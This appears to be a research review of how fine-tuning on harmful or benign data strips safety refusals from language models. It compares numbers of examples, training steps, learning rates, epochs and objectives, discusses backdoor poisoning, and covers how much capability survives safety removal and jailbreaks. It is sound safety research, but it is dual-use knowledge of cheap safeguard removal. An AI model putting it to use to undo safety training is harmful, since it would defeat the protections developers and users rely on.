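In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained six models with LoRA on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They trained each model three times at each number of examples, with different random choices of data and starting values. They counted an answer as a refusal only if it was coherent and contained an explicit refusal phrase near the beginning, and a run as successful if the refusal rate fell to 20% or less.

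| Model | Refusal rate before | Fewest examples at which all three runs succeeded | Refusal rate after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92–96% | 5 | 0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 91–93% | 5 | 0% |
| OLMo-2-13B-Instruct | 99–100% | 10 | 0–2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 97–99% | 25 | 0–1% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 99–100% | 25 | 1–6% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 99–100% | 25 | 0–2% |

Model size doesn't predict the threshold, since the largest model and one of the smallest both needed 25 examples. The two models that needed only five were also the two that refused least often at the start, but with only six models this may be a coincidence. The thresholds are also rough. One of the three OLMo-2-13B runs succeeded with five examples and all three did with ten, but in a separate batch of runs on the same model, none succeeded with either number. Close to the threshold, the result seems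 to depend on the particular examples and the random starting values.

The two 2026 studies show that the number of examples alone is a poor predictor of how often a fine-tuned model will refuse harmful requests. After ten harmful examples, Asif and Amiri's copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused 29.5% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. After only five, Lee and colleagues' copies refused between 0% and 5% of the AdvBench requests tested. Differences in training data, settings or scoring could explain this. In Asif and Amiri's LoRA results, the refusal rate and the rate of successful attacks always add up to 100%, so every response counts as one or the other. Lee and colleagues found many responses that were neither. Of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts, 8,917 contained no explicit refusal but were rated safe by Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as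 safe or unsafe. Counting those as refusals would raise the refusal rate by about ten percentage points on average.

Fine-tuning on more examples does not always make a model more harmful. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that with selected harmless examples, harmfulness peaked at about 50 to 100 examples and then fell.

### Examples or steps?

None of these curves separates the effect of more examples from that of more training steps, because a larger training set means more steps when the number of epochs is fixed. Lee and colleagues' main runs took 6 steps with 5 examples, 21 with 25 and 75 with 100. Their thresholds of 5, 10 and 25 examples could equally be thresholds of 6, 9 and 21 steps.

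A clean experiment would vary the number of examples while holding the number of training steps constant. With batches of 10, a researcher could train on 10 examples for 50 epochs, 50 examples for 10 epochs and 100 examples for 5 epochs. Every run would take 50 steps and process 500 examples, counting repeats. If all three runs did equal damage, repeating a few examples would be as damaging as training on more of them. If the 10-example run did less damage, the variety of examples would matter. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison with purely harmful data.

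Some experiments vary the number of harmful examples but keep the total fixed by making the rest harmless. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful and the rest were everyday instructions from Alpaca.

| Harmful examples out of 100 | Refusal rate | Answers that Llama-Guard judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 78–94% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 82–98% |
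| 35 | 0–2% | 98–100% |

Five harmful examples seem nearly enough when the number of steps is held constant, but they may account for only part of the effect, because the other 95 examples were probably not neutral. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 everyday instructions alone made the same model answer most harmful requests unsafely. The mixing experiment has no all-harmless run to compare against.

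*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) varied the number of harmful examples in a 1,000-example training set for Llama3-8B, filling the rest with grade-school maths problems. With 0, 100, 300 and 500 harmful examples, the model's harmful score was 2.2, 16.2, 57.3 and 71.3. The total stayed the same, so the number of training steps presumably did too. A hundred harmful examples were enough to bring Yang and colleagues' model to its plateau, but they had only a modest effect in this mixture, and the score was still rising between 300 and 500.

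The harmless data might explain the contrast, since everyday instructions teach a model to do what it is told, as harmful examples do, while worked maths problems may do this much less. This is only a plausible guess, because the two studies also used different models and scoring. The share of harmful examples can't explain the contrast, because a 5% share removed nearly all refusals in one experiment and a 10% share had little effect in the other.

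*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately to study backdoors, in which a model learns to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the poisoned examples scattered at random through the training data, success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there was. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved in the same way. Adding clean data adds training steps, so the total number of steps can't have been the main cause. The number of *harmful* steps could have been, because each extra poisoned example also gives the model another update towards the bad behaviour. Learning to respond to a trigger also differs from ceasing to refuse, so the result may not apply to safety removal.

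Adding examples of refusals to harmful data can make fine-tuning less damaging to safety. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same 100 harmful examples as before, but mixed in refusals. The harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with ten refusals, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100, which doubled the size of the original dataset. A provider that counts only the harmful examples in an upload, and ignores the rest, can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much fine-tuning will weaken the model's safety.

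### Why the curves flatten

A plateau could mean that the examples only bring out a behaviour the model already had, so that once it has switched from refusing to complying, there is nothing more to learn. It could also mean that the model keeps changing but the test has reached its ceiling and can't register any further change.

The breadth of the effect suggests that fine-tuning brings out behaviour the model already had. Ten examples can't teach a model how to answer 330 requests in 11 categories, so most of the knowledge must come from earlier training. Yang and colleagues trained only on English examples, but Llama's rate of prohibited answers rose from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. They also fine-tuned eight models from five organisations on 100 examples, and every model's rate on the English test ended between 98.0% and 99.5%. So small a dataset is unlikely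 to have taught eight different models a new skill almost equally well.

Evidence from the models' internal activations is more ambiguous. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested whether three models could still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones after training on 300 harmful examples. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, at each layer. In the late layers, its score stayed above 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, even though the models now complied with most harmful requests. Fine-tuning appears to have bypassed a safety mechanism and left it intact.

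However, Lee and colleagues ran a control that weakens this interpretation. They trained the same kind of probe on three base models that had never received safety training, and it scored 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. Most of the ability to separate harmful from harmless requests therefore comes from pretraining. Its survival shows that fine-tuning did not damage the model's general understanding, but gives little evidence about whether the learned habit of refusing remains.

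Experiments that reverse the damage give better evidence that refusals remain easy to recover. Zhang and colleagues found that training on a single safety example for a few epochs restored refusals, regardless of how many harmful examples the model had seen. If more harmful examples kept erasing more of the safety training, repair should have become harder as their number grew. However, a refusal example itself pushes the model strongly towards refusing, so the model may partly have relearned refusals quickly rather than recovered them.

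The ceiling explanation almost certainly applies to some of the refusal curves. After 100 examples, the refusal rate of Yang and colleagues' model could fall by only another half a percentage point. Yet annotators rated only 76% of its answers as extremely harmful, with 18% in the next category down and the rest lower still. Another 1,900 examples could have made those milder answers more harmful without affecting the refusal rate. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' mixing experiment, going from 15 to 35 harmful examples left the refusal rate at 0–2% while unsafe answers rose from 82–98% to 98–100%.

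A ceiling in the test explains the Llama results of Qi and colleagues less well. The harmfulness rate stuck at 80%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 91.8% on the same requests with the same judge, so the test could have registered more harm. Llama-2-7b-Chat could also exceed 80%, since it reached 87.9% in the experiment with 100 examples and six steps. The overall average score was 4.54 and 80% of answers scored 5, so the other 20% must have averaged about 2.7. Outright refusals should score 1, so many of these answers were probably partial compliance. When the harmfulness rate plateaus, the remaining answers can thus include both a few refusals and answers that comply but fall short of the top score, and more examples of the same kind evidently did little to reduce either.

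Lee and colleagues also looked for changes that a refusal rate would miss. While a fine-tuned model was answering, they replaced its internal state at one layer with the original model's, and looked for the earliest layer at which this restored at least half of the refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that layer was about 38% of the way through the network after five harmful examples, 44% after ten and 56% after 25. Refusals had already collapsed at five examples, so the damage kept spreading after the refusal rate had stopped falling. The spread then seems to have levelled off, because in all six models the average depth was the same at 50 examples as at 100. However, they sampled only eight layers per model, so they could have missed small shifts.

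Both explanations therefore appear to be partly right. Existing behaviour explains why so few examples are enough, and the limits of the test explain why five examples can look as damaging as 100. The difference between five and 100 examples shows when refusals are harder to remove. When Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers during training, the model still refused 91–96% of harmful requests after five examples. Its refusals held after ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

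## Experiments that vary epochs, learning rate and batch size

Experiments can also vary the amount of fine-tuning by keeping the examples fixed and training for more epochs or at a higher learning rate. Training on harmful examples can remove most refusals within a few steps, after which further epochs change little. Training on benign examples usually damages safety less, and the learning rate matters more than the number of epochs. Longer training on benign examples sometimes makes the model safer again.

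### Harmful data

Qi and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with different numbers of epochs and found that the number made little difference to the harmfulness rate. But when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten examples, none of them explicitly harmful, its harmfulness rate rose from 7.3% after three epochs to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

Much of this contrast probably comes from the number of steps. With a batch size of ten, an epoch takes ten steps on 100 examples and one step on ten examples. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found that six steps on harmful data, with larger batches, removed most of Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals. So a run with ten steps per epoch could plateau within the first epoch, while a run of three steps would end before reaching a plateau. GPT-3.5 Turbo's step counts are uncertain, but it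 saw ten times as much data in an epoch of 100 examples as in an epoch of ten.

The content of the examples also matters. Five epochs on ten explicitly harmful examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8%, compared with 49.1% after five epochs on examples that were not explicitly harmful.

Capping epochs gives a provider only weak protection against harmful data, because a single epoch may be enough to remove the model's safety behavior. Evaluators can learn more by testing the model after each of the first dozen steps than by comparing three epochs with ten.

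When a model is fine-tuned on harmful data, the learning rate should affect safety in much the same way as the number of steps, at least early on. In the theory of Springer and colleagues, the safety loss depends on the number of steps times the learning rate, so halving the rate should double the number of steps needed to reach the same safety loss. The learning-rate experiments below all use benign data, so they don't test this prediction.

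### Learning rate and batch size with benign data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions. They first removed 1,902 examples related to safety, which left about 50,000. They tried two learning rates and four batch sizes, and tested each model on the same 330 harmful requests. The original model's harmfulness rate was 0.3%.

| Batch size | Steps in the epoch (approximate) | Harmfulness rate at learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$ | Harmfulness rate at learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ |
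|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 32 | 1,570 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 16 | 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the harmfulness rate by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. The differences between batch sizes of 64 and 128 are too small to be meaningful, because each rate has a margin of error of four or five percentage points.

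The largest batch size and lower learning rate in the grid follow the official recommendations for Llama 2. A customer who uses them and uploads nothing harmful would still get a model that fully complies with about one in six harmful requests. With the most aggressive settings in the grid, the model would comply with nearly half.

Qi and colleagues suggest that large, unstable updates pull the model further from its safety training. A smaller batch makes each update noisier because it averages over fewer examples. But it also means more updates per epoch, and the grid can't separate the two effects.

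Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for newer and smaller models in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They trained with LoRA on 1,000 harmless examples and varied the scaling constant $\alpha$, which changes the effective learning rate. They measured compliance as the share of 440 harmful English prompts that the model went along with.

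| Model | Language of the training data | Compliance before | Lower scaling | Scaling four times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% |

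Stronger updates increased compliance with harmful prompts in both Gemma and Llama, but the size of the effect differed. With English data, the fourfold increase added 21 percentage points for Gemma and only three for Llama. Qwen complied with most harmful prompts before any fine-tuning, so there were few refusals to remove. Its compliance with harmful prompts fell after fine-tuning, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was simply deteriorating, since it also complied with fewer harmless requests.

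### Why learning rate and steps partly substitute for each other

In plain gradient descent, $n$ steps at a learning rate $\eta$ move the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at step $i$. If the gradient stays about the same throughout, the sum is $n$ times that gradient and the weights move in proportion to $\eta n$. Fifty steps at a rate of 0.001 then end in the same place as 100 steps at 0.0005.

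This equivalence is only approximate, because the gradient shrinks as the model learns its examples and the loss falls. Later steps therefore change the weights less than earlier ones. Doubling the length of a run that has already fitted its data has little further effect, which would explain why extra epochs on 100 harmful examples made so little difference.

The equivalence also fails when steps are too long. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 100, a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.001 gives a factor of 0.9, and the weights approach the minimum gradually. A rate of 0.03 gives a factor of −2, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side. No number of short steps reproduces this. A high learning rate can therefore move a model out of a region where it retains the effects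 of its earlier training, even if a lower rate would have fitted the new data without leaving that region.

Noise is a further complication because each batch pushes the weights partly in the direction that reduces loss on the whole dataset and partly in a random direction. The loss-reducing movement grows in proportion to $\eta n$, but the random movements partly cancel and grow only in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{n}$. Using four times as many steps at a quarter of the learning rate therefore leaves the loss-reducing movement unchanged and halves the random drift.

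This calculation is less exact for AdamW, the optimiser that Qi and colleagues used for Llama. AdamW rescales the updates so that the amount each weight moves depends mainly on the learning rate, even when the gradient is small. The distance moved should then grow somewhere between $\eta\sqrt{n}$ and $\eta n$.

The Alpaca grid allows a rough test of whether distance alone determines the damage. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 gives eight times as many steps, which should multiply the distance by between 2.8 and 8. Raising the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ should multiply it by 2.5. Based on distance alone, the small batch at the lower rate should have been at least as harmful as the large batch at the higher rate, but it was less harmful, at 23.6% compared with 34.2%. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a high learning rate damages refusals more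 than the extra distance would explain.

### Choosing safer settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage that others attribute to benign data itself. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before updating the weights, which has much the same effect as a larger batch. When gentler settings slowed learning, they trained for more epochs.

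The model gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of 520 harmful requests with the default settings and 4.6% with the best settings tested. An answer counted as unsafe if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. When a judge model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 instead, the average fell from 1.59 to 1.34, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the phrase list.

Kim and colleagues used MT-Bench to check that the safer model had still learned something. In this test of conversation and instruction following, a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10. The score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 with the safer settings. When they fine-tuned on Alpaca, unsafe answers fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

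These differences in utility are too small to support a claim in either direction. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same default Dolly model scores 3.88 on MT-Bench, and the gap between 3.88 and 4.46 is larger than the improvement from changing the settings. The comparison also doesn't show how much utility the model lost through fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues quote an official MT-Bench score of 6.27 for Llama-2-7b-Chat before fine-tuning. The two papers used different judges, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but fine-tuning with either the default or the safer settings may have reduced utility by far more than the difference between them.

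Other tests suggest that the capability loss is modest. Kim and colleagues repeated the Dolly experiment with two more models and scored all three models on complex harmless prompts.

| Model | Unsafe answers, default settings | Unsafe answers, best settings | Harmless-prompt score, default settings | Harmless-prompt score, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5 | 74.8 |
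| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6 | 80.0 |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9 | 77.6 |

The harmless-prompt score fell by five to nine points in all three models, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose. The safer settings may have left the models more cautious in general, which would help them refuse harmful requests and avoid false claims but make them less useful on unusual harmless requests.

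The improvement was also smaller on harder tests. On jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model out of refusing, Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a customer would have to find the safer settings by trial and error. Someone who tunes only for task performance has no particular reason to choose them.

Kim and colleagues explain their results by the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights. Across their runs, models gave more unsafe answers when this distance was larger. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared while MT-Bench scores fell only gradually, which supports the idea that refusals are more fragile than general ability.

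However, distance alone can't explain the damage. The noise that removed refusals had a standard deviation of 0.004. Added to each of about 7 billion weights, it would move the model by roughly $0.004\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}$, or about 330. The fine-tuned models seem to have moved by no more than about 6. If the two distances are on the same scale, fine-tuning caused its damage by moving the model about fifty times less, so the direction of the movement must also matter a great deal.

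Kim and colleagues also propose an alternative to searching for settings, which is to keep a running average of the weights during training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg},t} = 0.25\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1} + 0.75\,\theta_t$$

With this average, the rate of unsafe answers after training on Dolly fell to 2.7%, and the MT-Bench score was 4.33. The paper attributes this to the average retaining the original model's weights, but the formula doesn't support that. After ten steps, the original weights make up only $0.25^{10}$ of the average, or about one part in a million. If training instead continues from the averaged weights, the formula makes every step a quarter shorter, which seems too small a change to explain such a large effect.

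Some benign data causes almost no damage, regardless of how well the settings are chosen. When Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, unsafe answers stayed at 0.0%, and with 50,000 examples they rose only to 0.2%. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, similarly found that ordinary fine-tuning on tasks with definite answers, such as maths problems or multiple-choice questions, was unlikely to make a model harmful. A learning-rate curve measured on Alpaca or Dolly may therefore overstate the risk for a business that trains a model to sort invoices.

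### More epochs of benign data

Models fine-tuned on benign data for more epochs are often no less safe than those fine-tuned for fewer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca for one, three or five epochs.

| Model | Harmfulness rate before | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 13.0% |

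The changes for Llama are within the margin of error, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall from 31.8% to 23.0% is probably not due to chance. Qi and colleagues suggest the cause is overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse at other tasks, including answering harmful requests. Some refusals also seem to have returned, because the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers without a refusal phrase fell from 44.6% after one epoch to 37.9% after three.

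The effect of extra epochs also depends on the learning rate. Kim and colleagues found that at $5\times10^{-5}$ the share of unsafe answers stayed high however long they trained. At a lower rate, the share fell from 15.6% to 8.6% during training, with similar or better MT-Bench scores. In these runs, raising the learning rate had the opposite effect on safety from training longer at a low rate.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) followed this pattern in more detail in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They used LoRA to fine-tune four Llama and Qwen models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five benign datasets. Four of the datasets covered maths, science and reading comprehension and had answers that could be checked automatically, and the fifth was Alpaca. They trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA configurations, and tested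 every model on 1,840 harmful questions after each of five epochs.

Safety generally worsened during the first two epochs and then recovered. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been before fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B, which started with a high harmfulness rate of 27.0%, ended safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B became more harmful on average. Some readings are unreliable because the judge misclassified incoherent answers, particularly from models trained to reply with a single letter or word.

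Accuracy on the training task was usually highest after the last epoch, so a customer would be most likely to keep that version. For the two larger models, it was also one of the safer versions.

| Model | Training data | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths problems | 45.9% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
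| Llama-3.1-8B | Science questions | 48.1% | 74.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths problems | 44.4% | 76.8% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Maths problems | 9.7% | 35.8% | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The "after" columns describe the most accurate version of each model across all configurations and epochs. Large gains in accuracy came with changes in harmfulness of less than two percentage points. Measured after one epoch, the damage would have appeared greater than after five.

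Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the cause of the recovery is unclear. Their five epochs did not contribute equal amounts of training, because the learning rate declined linearly after a short warm-up. It averaged about 80% of its peak in the first epoch, warm-up included, and 10% in the last. The first two epochs accounted for slightly more than 60% of the learning rate summed over all training steps, and safety stopped getting worse at the end of the second. The declining rate explains why safety stopped getting worse, but not why it then recovered. Perhaps the early updates make the model more compliant in general and later ones replace that broad change with a narrower fit to the task, but none of these experiments tests that idea.

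Hawkins and colleagues found less evidence that safety recovered with further training and more that capabilities collapsed. They fine-tuned six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on their 1,000 harmless examples, translated into nine languages. Training for three epochs instead of one usually made little difference to how often the models complied with harmful requests in English. When they tested models in the language of the training data, the extra epochs sometimes reduced compliance, most clearly in Qwen3-0.6B. In a smaller set of runs with five epochs, compliance frequently fell to zero. They take this to mean that the models' capabilities had collapsed, so they could no longer give sensible answers to harmful requests or any others.

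Five epochs thus gave the best task accuracy in one study and apparently broken models in the other. The learning rate is a likely reason. Allowing for the LoRA scaling constant, Hawkins and colleagues trained at a fixed effective rate of about $4\times10^{-4}$. The corresponding rate for Vishnubhotla and colleagues peaked at $2\times10^{-4}$ and then declined, so it averaged only about a quarter as much over the run. The number of examples and the sizes of the models also differed. Still, the number of epochs is a poor guide to either safety or capability without the learning rate and its schedule.

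### Token budgets and training objectives

Epochs are also hard to compare between datasets of different sizes. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) instead fixed the total number of tokens processed during fine-tuning, at values from 25,000 to 800,000. If a maths problem and its solution take about 200 tokens, 25,000 tokens is roughly 125 examples, or about 60 steps at the paper's batch size of two. On the same assumption, 400,000 tokens is roughly 2,000 examples, or about 1,000 steps.

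They used these budgets to compare six training objectives, the formulas that define what training optimises. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Another penalised the model for moving away from the original model's answers. A third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), added a term to the usual loss that rewards the model for preferring a safe answer to an unsafe one. In a fourth, inoculation prompting, some training prompts explicitly asked for bad behaviour, so that the model might learn to associate such behaviour with being asked for it. The tasks were harmless, and the safety tests were mostly jailbreak prompts.

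The objectives produced similar rates of successful jailbreaks at 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, but the rates diverged at 200,000 to 400,000. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that vulnerability grew fastest with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and was lowest with ORPO. However, greater safety came with lower task performance. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 800,000 tokens of maths problems, 8.7% of jailbreaks succeeded with ORPO and accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% with inoculation prompting.

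The evidence that supervised fine-tuning is especially dangerous at large budgets is mixed. On maths problems, its jailbreak success rate rises steeply with budget, both under a jailbreak that tells the model to play a character with no rules and on average across the jailbreaks. But averaged over all budgets as well, its success rate was 8.5%, the second lowest of the six objectives. ORPO had the lowest, at 6.8%, and the objective that penalised movement away from the original model had the highest, at 11.5%. Supervised fine-tuning's low average is hard to reconcile with its steep rise, because if all six objectives were alike at small budgets and it deteriorated fastest, its average should have been among the highest.

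ORPO also had an advantage in its training data, which included unsafe answers marked as ones to avoid. Comparing it with supervised fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The extra data can't explain everything, though, because direct preference optimisation received the same kind of information and still became more vulnerable. The result on scale is more useful to an evaluator, because a test that ended at 50,000 tokens would have found little difference in safety between the six objectives, some of which differed later.

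## Capability tests before and after safety removal

Much of the evidence on how safety removal affects capability comes from simpler experiments than those above. Researchers test only one amount of fine-tuning and compare the model's benchmark scores before and after.

If a model stops refusing after fine-tuning and its capability scores hold, that one comparison proves that at least one combination of model, data and settings removes refusals with little measured capability loss. Someone who has the weights needs only one such combination. Reporting only the best of several settings doesn't weaken this conclusion, because an attacker can also try several, but it could mislead a provider who wants to know what an ordinary customer's run would do.

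A single comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning can't show how capability changes with the number of steps, or how much fine-tuning a model can undergo after losing its refusals before its capability drops. Suppose one model loses its refusals after 10 steps and starts to get worse at maths after 200, while another loses its refusals after 45 steps and starts to get worse at maths after 55. If both were tested only at 50 steps, they would look identical, although the range between the two changes is 190 steps for the first model and 10 for the second.

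A drop in capability is just as hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues' Llama model lost nearly 14 points on MMLU after five epochs of benign fine-tuning, but it might have lost much less in a shorter run. A single comparison that shows no loss is therefore enough to disprove the claim that removing refusals always damages a model, but one that shows a loss isn't enough to prove it.

### The 2023 comparisons

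Yang and colleagues gave their eight models six tests before and after full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Besides MMLU, they used GSM8K (grade-school word problems), BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, 23 difficult reasoning tasks), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (common sense about physical objects) and TyDiQA (questions about passages in 11 languages). The table gives the change in points for seven of the models. The eighth, Vicuna-13B, averaged 55.1 before fine-tuning and 55.0 after.

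| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | BoolQ | PIQA | TyDiQA | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +4.7 | −2.1 | −1.4 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | −0.1 | −2.5 | −1.1 | −1.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | +0.3 | +0.9 | −6.4 | −0.1 | +4.3 | +4.8 | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | −0.2 | −0.5 | +5.5 | +5.3 | +0.2 | +5.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 |
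| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | −0.2 | −0.8 | +7.9 | +0.1 | −6.3 | −4.7 | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | −0.2 | −3.0 | +8.3 | +0.9 | +1.0 | −3.1 | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | −0.5 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −1.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 |

Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, barely changed. Scores on GSM8K, a maths test, fell in seven of the eight models. The exception, Falcon, started at 3.6%, so it had little room to fall. No single fall is convincing, because GSM8K has 1,319 problems and scores in this range have a margin of error of two to three points. But if rises and falls were equally likely, scores would fall in seven or more of the eight models only about 3.5% of the time, so there was probably a small real loss in maths. Vicuna-7B lost a tenth of its original maths score, while its MMLU score fell from 51.3% to 50.8%.

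The reasoning scores changed much more, and mostly rose. Yang and colleagues suggest that safety training had restricted some abilities and that fine-tuning lifted those restrictions. A change in answer format could also have raised the scores, since BBH scoring requires an exact match. Reading comprehension scores stayed about the same or improved, except for Llama-2-13B-Chat, whose score fell by 1.3 points.

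The average score is a poor summary of these changes. Baichuan 2-7B's average fell by only 0.7 points, but it combines a large gain in reasoning with substantial losses in common sense and in other languages.

Researchers tested instruction following by giving the original and fine-tuned models 780 everyday prompts from four collections. GPT-4 compared the answers, and a reward model scored them. Neither method showed an obvious difference. On one of the collections, GPT-4's choices matched a human annotator's 95% of the time. However, Llama-2-13B-Chat's TruthfulQA score fell as the number of harmful fine-tuning examples increased, so the capability loss at 100 examples does not reliably indicate the loss at 2,000.

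A much larger model gave a similar result. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA on one GPU for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The fine-tuned model refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, just under 1%. In a second test, using 783 harmful requests the researchers wrote with GPT-4's help, refusals fell from 744 to 5.

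MMLU rose from 0.62 to 0.63, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, rose from 0.82 to 0.83. But these were the only two capability tests, and both are multiple-choice. Lermen and colleagues withheld their dataset and exact method to prevent misuse, so readers can't tell how much fine-tuning produced this result.

Fine-tuning can often undo post-training protections cheaply, and this is no longer very controversial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) makes this claim but adds that the effort required varies and is not always clear. Researchers still disagree about how much performance the model loses on tasks harder than four-option multiple-choice questions.

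### Whether the answers are still correct

It is hard to check directly whether a model correctly answers the requests it used to refuse. Few people can judge whether dangerous instructions would work, and publishing an answer key would be dangerous.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse either maths problems or multiple-choice biology questions, bypassed the refusals in various ways and marked the answers. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

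$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after the bypass}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Accuracy before the bypass is measured on the model without the added refusals. Accuracy after the bypass counts only the questions the model answered, so a bypass that often fails isn't penalised twice. Llama 3.1 70B originally scored 93.9% on GSM8K. A tax of 92%, the highest that Nikolić and colleagues found for mathematical reasoning, would reduce that score to about 7.5%.

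That headline figure comes from a bypass that rewrites the prompt, so it is not evidence that safety-removal fine-tuning makes a model incompetent. When the researchers removed the refusals by further fine-tuning instead, the 70B model largely kept its accuracy on both maths and biology.

The fine-tuning result is also weaker evidence than it looks that removing refusals causes little capability loss. The fine-tuning used ordinary questions and answers from the forbidden subject, so a model that had learned to refuse maths got practice at maths, which could have hidden some damage. Fine-tuning on harmful requests to remove safety training gives no such practice. The refusals were also artificial and recent, and they may have been easier to remove without damaging capability than those a developer builds in over months.

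Stronger models appear to lose less capability under prompt-based jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort. Losses were larger on reasoning tasks than on recall tasks.
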